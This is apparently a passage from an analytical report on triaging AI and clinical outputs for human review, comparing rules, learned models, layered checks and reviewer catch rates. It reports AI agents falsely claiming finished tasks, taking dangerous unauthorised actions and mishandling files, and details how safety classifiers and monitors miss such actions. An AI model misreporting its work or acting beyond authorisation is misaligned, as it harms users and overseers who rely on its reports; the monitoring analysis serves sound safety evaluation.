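The gap in accuracy is about 15 images in 1,000, much smaller than the variation between the five parts. Both versions were run on the same images, so a paired comparison could have shown whether the gap was consistent, but the paper doesn't include one. The accuracy figures also count the suggested labels on cases that went to people, so they don't measure errors in the low-risk tier.

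The system's 5% limit applies to errors among released cases. Within that limit, the language-model version could release 98.9% of cases, compared with 98.5% for the fixed order. These are the highest shares achievable on the test images, so they are not guaranteed for new ones. Half of the images showed edema, a much higher share than most hospitals would see.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) also found that, across three language models, a learned rule for choosing which parts of an AI-assisted decision to send to people was never significantly better than always sending the same parts. The learned rule was slightly worse in some set-ups, most visibly when the researchers fitted it on 2019 data and used it on 2021 data.

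### How written rules fail

Written rules do badly when a flaw depends on something that can't be listed. The same command to delete a folder might be routine cleaning or sabotage, and a rule based only on the command can't distinguish the two. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents, using attacks that mostly depended on the intent behind an action. Fixed rules judged 48.1% of cases correctly, while four language-model judges got between 83.6% and 85.2%. The rules did much better on threats with a recognisable signature.

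A rule that lists forbidden actions lets every new kind of harmful action into the low-risk tier. Listing allowed actions instead reduces misses but refers more cases, because anything unfamiliar goes to review. The hospital's blood-count rules take this second approach, releasing a result only if every value is within its limits.

Such rules over-refer because every new condition adds referrals. Ten independent conditions that each wrongly hold 3% of sound outputs together hold 26%. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that a laboratory's rules released 71.1% of individual tests but only 21% of whole tubes of blood, because a tube usually has several tests and is held if any one of them is held. Fixed cut-offs can also over-refer when the data change. Nti's system had a cut-off for flagging unfamiliar malware, and on one data set it flagged all 8,790 test samples.

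When a written rule sends too many cases to review, staff can usually identify which part is responsible. The laboratory counted its held results by cause and found that the most common was a value outside the set limits, followed by a large change from the patient's previous result. A laboratory can loosen one limit and calculate from old results how many more would be released without review, but it still needs labels to know how many of those would be flawed.

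Some rules fail because an assumption behind them is wrong. The home-monitoring rule that used each patient's own range missed 82% of the readings that needed action because it treated a patient's readings as normal if they were always bad. A clinician reading the rule could have predicted the problem, though perhaps not its size.

### How learned models fail

Besides making confident errors, a learned model can rank cases worse than a crude rule does. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model on 1.59 million security alerts, with enough staff to review a quarter of them. The model's choices included 6.0% of the alert groups that belonged to real incidents, while a rule that ranked alerts by how many there were included 42.4%. Larger models did about as badly as the first, with 4.8% to 8.1%. The models saw only the type of alert and a rough count.

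A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge, either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases where an AI agent falsely claimed to have finished a task. Small classifiers that used only word frequencies, and were trained on labelled examples from similar tasks, found four to eight times as many of these claims as the best language-model judge did with the same number of human reviews.

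Learned models, like written rules, can also send too many cases to review. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had broken a policy in 207 cases on which human annotators agreed. The model flagged 77% of the cases, while the annotators flagged 20%. It raised 121 false alarms and missed four of about 42 real violations, a miss rate of nearly 10%. A triage rule using these verdicts would send most cases to staff and still exceed a 5% cap on the miss rate.

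A model can also miss problems that its labels leave out. The blood-count labels did not cover fragmented red cells, which can be a sign of a dangerous clotting disorder, because the data had no detailed record of them. XGBoost received the analyser's flag for fragments as an input, but it was not trained to hold a result for that flag alone. If it released a sample whose only problem was fragmented cells, the study would count the release as correct. The hospital's own rules hold any sample with a red-cell warning. Because the labels were narrower than these rules, the measured miss rate does not cover red-cell problems.

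Finally, a model can change its decisions when someone updates it, even for cases about which it has no new information. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update to a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. The old model used details such as age and vital signs. The new one also used laboratory results, which 83% of patients had three hours after arrival. For comparison, the researchers retrained the old model on more data without adding the laboratory results. Each model then listed the 20% of patients with the highest risk:

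| | Retrained, old inputs | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The update improved the overall result but made the model almost useless for patients without tests. In a typical test set, 889 untested patients were later admitted, and the list included only 38 of them, down from 167. Most of the loss occurred because the model learned that doctors are less likely to test patients who look well, so it lowered the predicted risk of anyone without a test. This made the predicted risks for untested patients more accurate on average. But it did not improve the ranking among untested patients, and it moved tested patients ahead of them.

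The share also fell at a second hospital, from 22.6% to 4.9%. Separate thresholds for patients with and without tests brought the share back up to 18.7% at the first hospital and 22.4% at the second, and the overall catch rate hardly changed. A company that adds a new signal to its score should therefore count misses separately for answers that lack the signal.

Even retraining without new inputs can change individual decisions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) suggests training a second model on a different random sample of the same data and checking where the two disagree. On all eight chemistry data sets tested, this was better than a single model's uncertainty at identifying the predictions most likely to flip. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that an organisation also has to requalify its threshold after retraining. A threshold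 of 30 may let through different flawed answers on the new score than it did on the old one.

### Are rules safer because people can read them?

People often argue that written rules are safer because anyone can read a rule and see in advance what it will release, and people can correct the faults they see. They add that nobody can inspect a learned model in the same way.

A reader can see which conditions a written rule checks but not how many flawed outputs meet them. Anyone could read the hospital's blood-count limits, but it took thousands of labelled results to find that the rules missed 11% of the labelled flaws. Checking whether a written rule or a learned model meets a cap on misses therefore requires labelled outputs.

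People also can't always apply a readable rule the same way. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), one annotator examined 53 rules from FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, and judged that a fixed procedure could settle only 20 of them. The others were ambiguous or needed judgement. Breaking rules into smaller conditions helped, since 153 of the 231 conditions were checkable. The HEART score has a smaller version of this problem, because ambulance staff and doctors gave the same patients different points for history.

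A rule's behaviour also depends partly on things outside its text. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases in which hospital alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, or failed to appear, because of how the rules handled the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body. For example, a rule meant to warn that a patient isn't receiving a drug could stay silent because the patient uses a skin cream containing it. The rule would look correct to anyone who didn't open the list. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* adds software releases, changes in hospital policy and conflicts between alerts as causes of similar failures.

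Being able to read a rule does help after a miss. Staff can find the condition that let the output through, change it, and check that the change would have stopped that output. With a learned model, they can add the case to the training data, but retraining may change other decisions. Readers can also notice what a rule leaves out. If a points score gave zero points to patients without a blood test, a doctor could see that and question it. By contrast, Siddappa and colleagues needed several experiments to find out why their model had pushed untested patients down the list.

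Learned models can also gain some of this benefit. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) gave a language model either a list of danger signs or the explicit decision rules that clinicians follow. Its miss rate was 43.5% with the list and 16.3% with the rules. A version that staff could audit rule by rule had a miss rate of 19.0%, with a confidence interval that overlapped the one for 16.3%. Making the system auditable may have raised the miss rate slightly, but by much less than the explicit rules lowered it.

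A written rule's misses are easier to explain and repair than a learned model's because people can read the rule. This is a good reason to prefer the rule when the two have similar miss rates and review loads. But being readable doesn't reduce the number of misses, and a rule that nobody has tested against labelled outputs may be less safe than a model that has passed such a test.

| | Written rule | Learned score |
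|---|---|---|
| Fit to a cap | Often has few thresholds, so the nearest one that meets the cap may need many extra reviews | Usually has more thresholds and can come close to the cap, but tied scores cause the same problem |
| Data needed | None to write it; labelled flawed outputs to show that it meets the cap | The same labelled outputs to set the threshold, plus separate training data (about 50,000 blood counts in the Thai study); a language-model judge may need no training |
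| Audit | Staff can trace a release to a condition, but must also check the lists and software behind it | Staff can count misses but often can't explain them, and must count again after each retraining |
| Unfamiliar cases | A list of forbidden things releases them; a list of allowed things sends them to review | May recognise a new version of a known flaw, or release something new with high confidence |

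Most of the work in comparing the company's checklist with its judge model is labeling answers, which either method requires anyway. The company could run both on 100 of its 200 flawed answers and a sample of sound ones, and see which needs fewer reviews to meet the cap. It would then set that method's threshold on the other 100 flawed answers, where a 5% cap at 95% confidence allows one miss.

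## Combining rules and models in layers

The company can run answers through both its checklist and its judge model, and the effect on the miss rate depends on what happens when the two disagree.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose the checklist and the judge each miss 20 of the 200 flawed answers (10%) and flag 1,960 of the 9,800 sound ones (20%). The company can combine them in two ways.

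Under a unanimous rule, an answer goes out only if both layers clear it; otherwise it goes to staff. A flawed answer then gets through only if both layers miss it. If the layers have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is *m*₁ × *m*₂, which here is 1%, or two answers. If the judge misses exactly the same 20 answers as the checklist, the combined miss rate stays at 10%, and the company has paid for a judge that catches no additional flawed answers.

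Under an overturning rule, the judge reads only the answers that the checklist flagged and releases those it considers sound. A flawed answer now gets through if either layer makes a mistake:

miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *q*

where *q* is the share of correctly flagged answers that the judge wrongly releases. With independent errors *q* is 10%, and the miss rate is 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%. The judge never sees the 20 flawed answers that the checklist cleared, so it can't rescue any of them. Compared with the checklist alone, misses can only rise or stay the same.

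| Rule | Errors | Misses | Sound answers sent to staff | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist alone | | 20 (10%) | 1,960 | 21.4% |
| Unanimous | independent | 2 (1%) | 3,528 | 37.3% |
| Unanimous | fully shared | 20 (10%) | 1,960 | 21.4% |
| Overturning | independent | 38 (19%) | 392 | 5.5% |
| Overturning | fully shared | 20 (10%) | 1,960 | 21.4% |

If two layers have equal miss rates and make independent errors, the miss rate each can have under a 5% cap depends on how their decisions are combined. When an output skips review only if both layers clear it, each layer can miss up to 22% of the outputs that need review. When the second layer can also clear outputs that the first flagged, each can miss only up to 2.5%.

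Real errors usually fall somewhere between independent and shared, because some flaws are hard for any checker to see. If both layers have miss rate *m* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the unanimous rule misses

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

At *m* = 10%, a correlation of 0.1 between the two layers' misses nearly doubles the combined miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 3.7%. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore gives an optimistic planning estimate. The company can test the combination directly by running it on the labelled sample and counting the misses. If it found none among the 200 flawed answers, it could say with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take at least 299 flawed answers with no misses.

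Layers also lose information. An answer that scores just under the threshold on both layers counts as safe, although two near-flags may be worse than one clear flag. A single score that takes the checklist's points as inputs can account for this, as the Thai blood-count model did with the analyser's warnings. Layers remain popular because they are cheap to run and easy to change. Under a unanimous rule, the company can run the free check first and skip the judge for any answer that check has already sent to staff. It can also edit one layer without retraining the other.

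### RADAR at Meta

Meta uses a unanimous rule for code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes RADAR, which decides which code changes can enter the company's codebase without a person reading them first. In one year, lines per change roughly doubled and changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

For changes that AI agents write, RADAR has three layers, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person:

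1. Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law and code that needs extra reviewers. The change must also come from an approved source, usually a "runbook", which is a saved set of instructions for one type of task, such as deleting unused code. Over the previous 60 days the runbook must have caused no production incidents and had few reverts (changes that engineers later undid) and few rejections by human reviewers.
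2. A trained model, the Diff Risk Score, ranks the change by its chance of causing a production incident, and the change must fall among the safest.
3. A language model reads the code and compares it with lists of safe patterns, such as formatting or added tests, and warning signs, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the change only if it finds no warning signs and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or more.

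Approved changes then wait for a set period when a person can still reject them. Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook keep any one source from flooding the system.

The thresholds for the risk score are percentiles. The default for human-written code is P5, which lets through only the safest 5% of changes. AI sources without an established record get P20, and approved runbooks with a good record get P50. For human-written code, the author can immediately release a change that passes the checks and have a person review it afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter check can skip that later review.

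Some changes skip layers. When a tool rewrites code by a fixed recipe without a language model, people vet the recipe once, and its changes need neither a risk score nor a language-model review. One part of Meta has set the risk threshold for automated changes so loosely that it effectively relies on the language-model reviewer. Under a unanimous rule, removing a layer can only add misses. The added misses are the flaws that only that layer would have caught, and Meta doesn't report their number for any layer.

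RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them (62%), with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. Engineers reverted the changes it released at a third of the rate of other changes, and those it released caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

### Why those ratios are not a miss rate

The two ratios compare flaws per change, so they are closer to a false omission rate. To get a miss rate, Meta would also need to know how many flawed changes RADAR had stopped.

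The risk score shows how much the miss rate can differ from the incident rate among cleared changes. Meta gives the example of a threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. At that threshold, the score alone would have a miss rate of 40%, but the incident rate among the 90% of changes it cleared would be about 13 times lower than among those it flagged. RADAR's actual thresholds are much stricter, so its score must miss fewer, but Meta doesn't say how many.

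RADAR also picks changes that look safe, such as deletions of unused code, which rarely break anything whoever reviews them. Suppose RADAR's changes cause one incident per 100,000 and other changes cause 50, a ratio of one fiftieth. If RADAR's changes would have caused only 0.5 incidents per 100,000 under human review, RADAR would have doubled their incident rate despite that low ratio. Meta acknowledges that it did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Sending a random share of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers anyway would give a fair comparison.

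Experts at Meta examined every incident by hand, and a footnote appears to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If they were right, none of those incidents counts as a miss, because a flawed output is one that careful review would have stopped. But their judgement covers only incidents, and engineers can fix a bug without declaring one. They can also revert a change merely as a precaution.

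The results depend heavily on which outcome is measured. If RADAR had handled half of all Meta's changes, its changes would account for 2% of the incidents but 25% of the reverts. Neither share is a true miss rate, since both leave out flawed changes that reviewers stopped before release. Meta also calculates its rates over all reviewed changes, including about 203,600 that RADAR did not release. If every incident among the reviewed changes came from those RADAR released, the incident rate per released change would be 1.6 times as high, or about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

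Another problem is that percentile thresholds fix the share of changes released instead of the risk. P50 passes the safest half of changes, however risky that half has become. If AI agents started writing worse code and every change became twice as risky, the scores would keep the same order and the same half would pass. Meta would see no change in that share, although twice as many flawed changes would get through. The fixed review load in the company's first week had the same weakness.

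Meta relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50, and the approval rate reached 60.31%. The paper concludes that safety did not suffer, but the data can't confirm this because it gives the same two ratios only for all 535,290 changes combined, not separately for before and after the threshold was relaxed.

A reviewer's miss rate can be measured directly on changes whose correctness is already known. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) measures the share of wrong code patches that AI reviewers accept, which is their miss rate, and the share of correct patches they reject. It also calculates the share of accepted patches that are correct, assuming that 16.7% of all patches are wrong. That base rate comes from a published set of verdicts that rejects 1,162 of 6,973 passing patches for Django, a framework for building websites. At that rate, if a reviewer accepted 10% of wrong patches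 and rejected 10% of correct ones, only 2.2% of the patches it accepted would be wrong (its false omission rate).

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and that people who approve so many stop paying close attention. Users can also switch the requests off altogether, which leaves nothing to stop a dangerous action. Auto mode is meant as a middle course. It decides on the user's behalf in three steps:

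1. A fixed list releases tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. Narrow permissions that the user has already granted also apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, which would keep the riskiest commands from ever reaching step 3.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because version control keeps a record that people can check.
3. A classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and unauthorised, handles everything else.

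The classifier has two stages. Stage 1 gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. Stage 2 runs only on actions that stage 1 flagged. It rereads the same input, reasons in writing, and can release the action, which makes it an overturning rule. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The user steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so in practice flagged actions are mostly blocked without human review.

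Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 dangerous actions from real sessions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send private data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 released about 95% of the harmless actions that stage 1 had flagged and about 11% of the flagged dangerous actions from real sessions. The formula for an overturning rule gives the same overall miss rate, 6.6% + 93.4% × 11% ≈ 17%. Stage 2 can only release flagged actions, so no statistical test is needed to show that it adds misses on a given set of actions.

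The size of the miss rate is much less certain. Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is nine, which gives an exact binomial 95% confidence interval of 8% to 30%. Showing at 95% confidence that the classifier meets a 5% cap would take at least 59 cases, even with no misses. The 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs.

The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to catch too. Anthropic also tuned stage 1 on this set, so 6.6% is probably optimistic. The thousand generated attempts give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but they cover only one kind of danger and did not come from real agents.

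In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. More reasoning can't supply evidence of consent that the input doesn't contain. Different input might help, but Anthropic's experiments with it went badly. Adding the agent's own messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse on the 52 cases. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

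Whether stage 2 is worth having depends on how common dangerous actions are. Per 10,000 harmless actions, it prevents about 810 needless blocks. If there were also ten dangerous actions, it would let through about one more dangerous action. A needless block usually means one retry by the agent, so an organisation would have to decide whether one dangerous action is worse than 810 retries, as it might well be on a production database.

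For someone who had switched off all permission requests, auto mode lowers the miss rate from 100% to 17%. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action, and that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The next section describes an experiment that tests how careful human review usually is by comparing auto mode with human approvers.

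Auto mode also has a second check, combined with the classifier in the unanimous way. It scans the text that the agent reads, such as web pages, for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The classifier doesn't receive that text, so the same instruction can't directly mislead both checks. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one. The design makes shared errors less likely, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for the two checks combined.

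### Escalating only the uncertain cases

Letting a later layer overturn an earlier layer's flags does less damage if it can't overturn the flags the earlier layer is sure about. Broyde and Joshi (2026) tested this in *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* on text for a clinical assistant. They generated 500 texts that each broke one of four policies: no private patient data, no diagnoses or prescriptions, plain language, and no disparaging of the clinic. They also generated 500 matched texts that followed all four.

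The small model is meant to run on a hospital's own server, but the researchers tested it on a laptop, where it scored each text in 39 milliseconds. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which the same laptop reached over the internet, took 569 milliseconds and gave only a verdict. Alone, the small model missed 9 violations and Gemini missed 7, and they had no errors in common.

Errors that never overlap are ideal for a unanimous rule and the worst case for an overturning one. When Gemini had the final say on every text that scored 0.50 or more, the combination missed all 9 violations that the small model had cleared and all 7 that Gemini overturned:

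| Texts that Gemini decides | Misses (of 500) | Share sent to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0% |
| All | 7 | 100% |
| Score of 0.50 or more | 16 | 49.3% |
| Score of 0.05 or more | 8 | 51.7% |
| Scores from 0.20 to 0.80 | 3 | 1.9% |
| Scores from 0.10 to 0.90 | 3 | 3.1% |
| Scores from 0.05 to 0.95 | 6 | 6.2% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 recovered eight of the small model's nine misses, but Gemini still rejected seven texts that the small model had correctly flagged. With an uncertain band, Gemini classifies only the texts that score between two thresholds, and the small model classifies the rest. Six of Gemini's seven misses had small-model scores of at least 0.917, so a band that ends at 0.90 leaves them to the small model. The widest band includes some of them, so it misses more than the two narrower bands.

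Broyde and Joshi fixed the bands in advance, so the results don't come from searching for the best one. The difference between three and six misses among 500 is too small to show which band is best, but the gap between three and 16 is convincing for these texts.

They did not report a unanimous rule, in which a flag from either model blocks the text. By their figures, it would have missed no harmful texts and wrongly blocked three harmless ones, while none of the bands wrongly blocked any. The reason to avoid this rule is that it would be slow, because Gemini would have to check every text the small model cleared, which is nearly all of them in ordinary use.

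The small model and Gemini shared no misses, partly because they tended to miss different kinds of violations. Seven of the small model's nine misses were texts that were too hard to read, while five of Gemini's seven were diagnoses or prescriptions. Still, with so few misses, independent errors would also have produced no overlap nearly nine times out of ten. Gemini caught all nine violations that the small model missed, but its true miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 28%.

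The texts are artificial, clinical experts did not check the full set, and half of the texts are violations. This high share of violations makes the single threshold appear to send more texts to Gemini than it would in practice. If 2% of texts were violations, as at the company, a single threshold of 0.50 would send only about 2.4% of texts to Gemini, because it escalates mostly violations. The widest band would send 3.7%. The main problem with the single threshold is its 16 misses.

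For the company, this suggests sending outputs with mid-range checklist totals to the judge model and those with the highest totals to staff, regardless of the judge's verdict. Anthropic's stage 1 outputs only yes or no, so it has no middle range to pass on. A score from the same model, such as the probability it gives to "yes", might provide one, though blocking the highest scores outright would bring back some of the needless blocks.

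### Misuse flags that reach people

Human reviewers who read flagged cases are also an overturning layer, because they can dismiss a flag but never see the cases that earlier layers let through.

AI companies use this arrangement to look for misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations about violence and trained staff who read them in context. The staff then dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user. The document gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer removes.

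Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does include counts, from a review of conversations that contractors had held with its models while filters against biological-weapons content were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* sets out the steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had written in the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.
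2. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output from a model in order to test it.
3. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

Staff read 92 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts (8%) and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had content that could be used for good or harm. Most of the other transcripts were cleared because of where they came from, so in effect a written rule overturned the model's flags.

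The 30 random transcripts make that rule testable. With no misuse among them, the 378 could still include up to about 35 cases at 95% confidence. That matters because a red-teaming label did not prove that a conversation was harmless. The Next Web reports that Anthropic concedes one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person before April 2026, including for red-teaming. The counts also exclude harmful transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which an overturning rule cannot catch.

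Anthropic monitors its own agents in a similar way. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, whose post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the same report, a second automated stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 records of agents' work a week to human reviewers.

In a separate search for cybersecurity incidents that its models had caused, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. Together, the two stages found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. With only four known cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Anthropic's knowledge of these incidents may also have shaped what the scan looked for.

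## What human reviewers catch

A cap on the miss rate limits only the flawed outputs that skip human review. Reviewers also mistakenly approve some of the flawed outputs they read.

### The miss rate of the whole system

Let *m* be the miss rate of the triage rule and *h* the reviewer catch rate (the *r* of the break-even formula). Of all flawed outputs, a share *m* goes out unread. The remaining 1 − *m* reach a reviewer, who lets through a share 1 − *h* of them. Therefore:

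total miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *h*)

| Reviewer catch rate | Total miss rate if triage misses 5% | Total miss rate if triage misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| 80% | 24% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| 13.6% | 87.1% | 86.5% |

With a triage miss rate of 1%, the total miss rate is about 11% if reviewers catch 90% of the flaws they see, and about 87% if they catch 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured in an experiment with software testers. The total cannot fall below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the share of flaws reviewers catch among those they see, however strict the cap.

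A stricter cap, like full deferral, can raise the total if it makes staff read too fast. When the company lowers its threshold from 30 to 15, the total rises if the staff's catch rate falls from 80% to below about 77%.

Outputs that a reviewer has approved usually don't get checked again. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food-assistance payments, in which flagged cases get one review and unflagged cases remain eligible for the ordinary checks. When reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, 27 jurisdictions reached the target error rate. When they corrected 60%, only 24 did. Failed corrections hurt the combined approach more than errors the AI had not flagged, because ordinary checks could still find those errors.

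### One dangerous command among the prompts

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August post explaining why a classifier would replace most permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier:

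| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so a person checking the commands the classifier allowed would have added about half a percentage point. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check matters.

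Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its post doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in these sessions. Testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Both should have made the commands easier to catch. For triage, the main limitation is that testers saw every prompt, while a triage rule would have removed many of the harmless ones first.

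Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users had chosen their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

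### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term approval fatigue for the loss of attention that comes with approving many requests. According to its August figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they do read some requests. However, people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

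A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, so the catch rate in those sessions is zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

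### Whether a richer pile helps

Triage may make reviewers better at catching flaws because they read fewer outputs and a larger share of those are flawed. In the company's review tier, 4.75% of answers are flawed, compared with 2% of all answers. Bernstein and colleagues similarly assumed that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find some of the cancers they had missed before.

Anthropic's figures on session length support the fatigue part of the argument, but the catch rate was only 17% even early in a session. If triage only kept testers as alert as they were at the start, a 1% triage miss rate would still mean a total miss rate of 83%.

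There is stronger evidence that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of exams with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 exams in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work.

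The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. But rarity alone may not explain it either. In the usual model of such decisions, a reader who becomes readier to report cancer finds more of it but also raises more false alarms. If only readiness had changed, a drop in misses from the clinic's 30% to the laboratory's 12% would have come with a rise in false alarms from 20% to about 42%. False alarms rose only to 27%, so the radiologists may have read more accurately in the laboratory, though with 50 cancers the difference could be chance.

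*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared tasks where 2% to 5% of the images contained a target with tasks where about half did. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other images did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger effects, so the average is probably too high.

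These results suggest that when a larger share of the outputs under review are bad, reviewers catch more of them but also wrongly stop more sound ones. They also suggest that the company's gain would be small. The shift grew with the difference in the share of targets, and the smallest difference in the analysis was 25 percentage points, while triage raises the company's share only from 2% to 4.75%. The effect also did not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no more misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

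### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of AI-sorted reading in practice is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each exam, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

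The radiologists saw the scores as they read. The researchers wanted the scores to bias them toward raising fewer false alarms where cancer was unlikely and missing fewer cancers where it was likely. For exams scored 8 or above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after their own reading.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
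| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last two rows come from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). These rows count cancers that appeared between screenings or within two years of the last one, so they measure the whole system. The total miss rate was 19.5% with AI and 26.2% without it, even though radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. The rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result shows only that AI-supported screening was not much worse on that measure.

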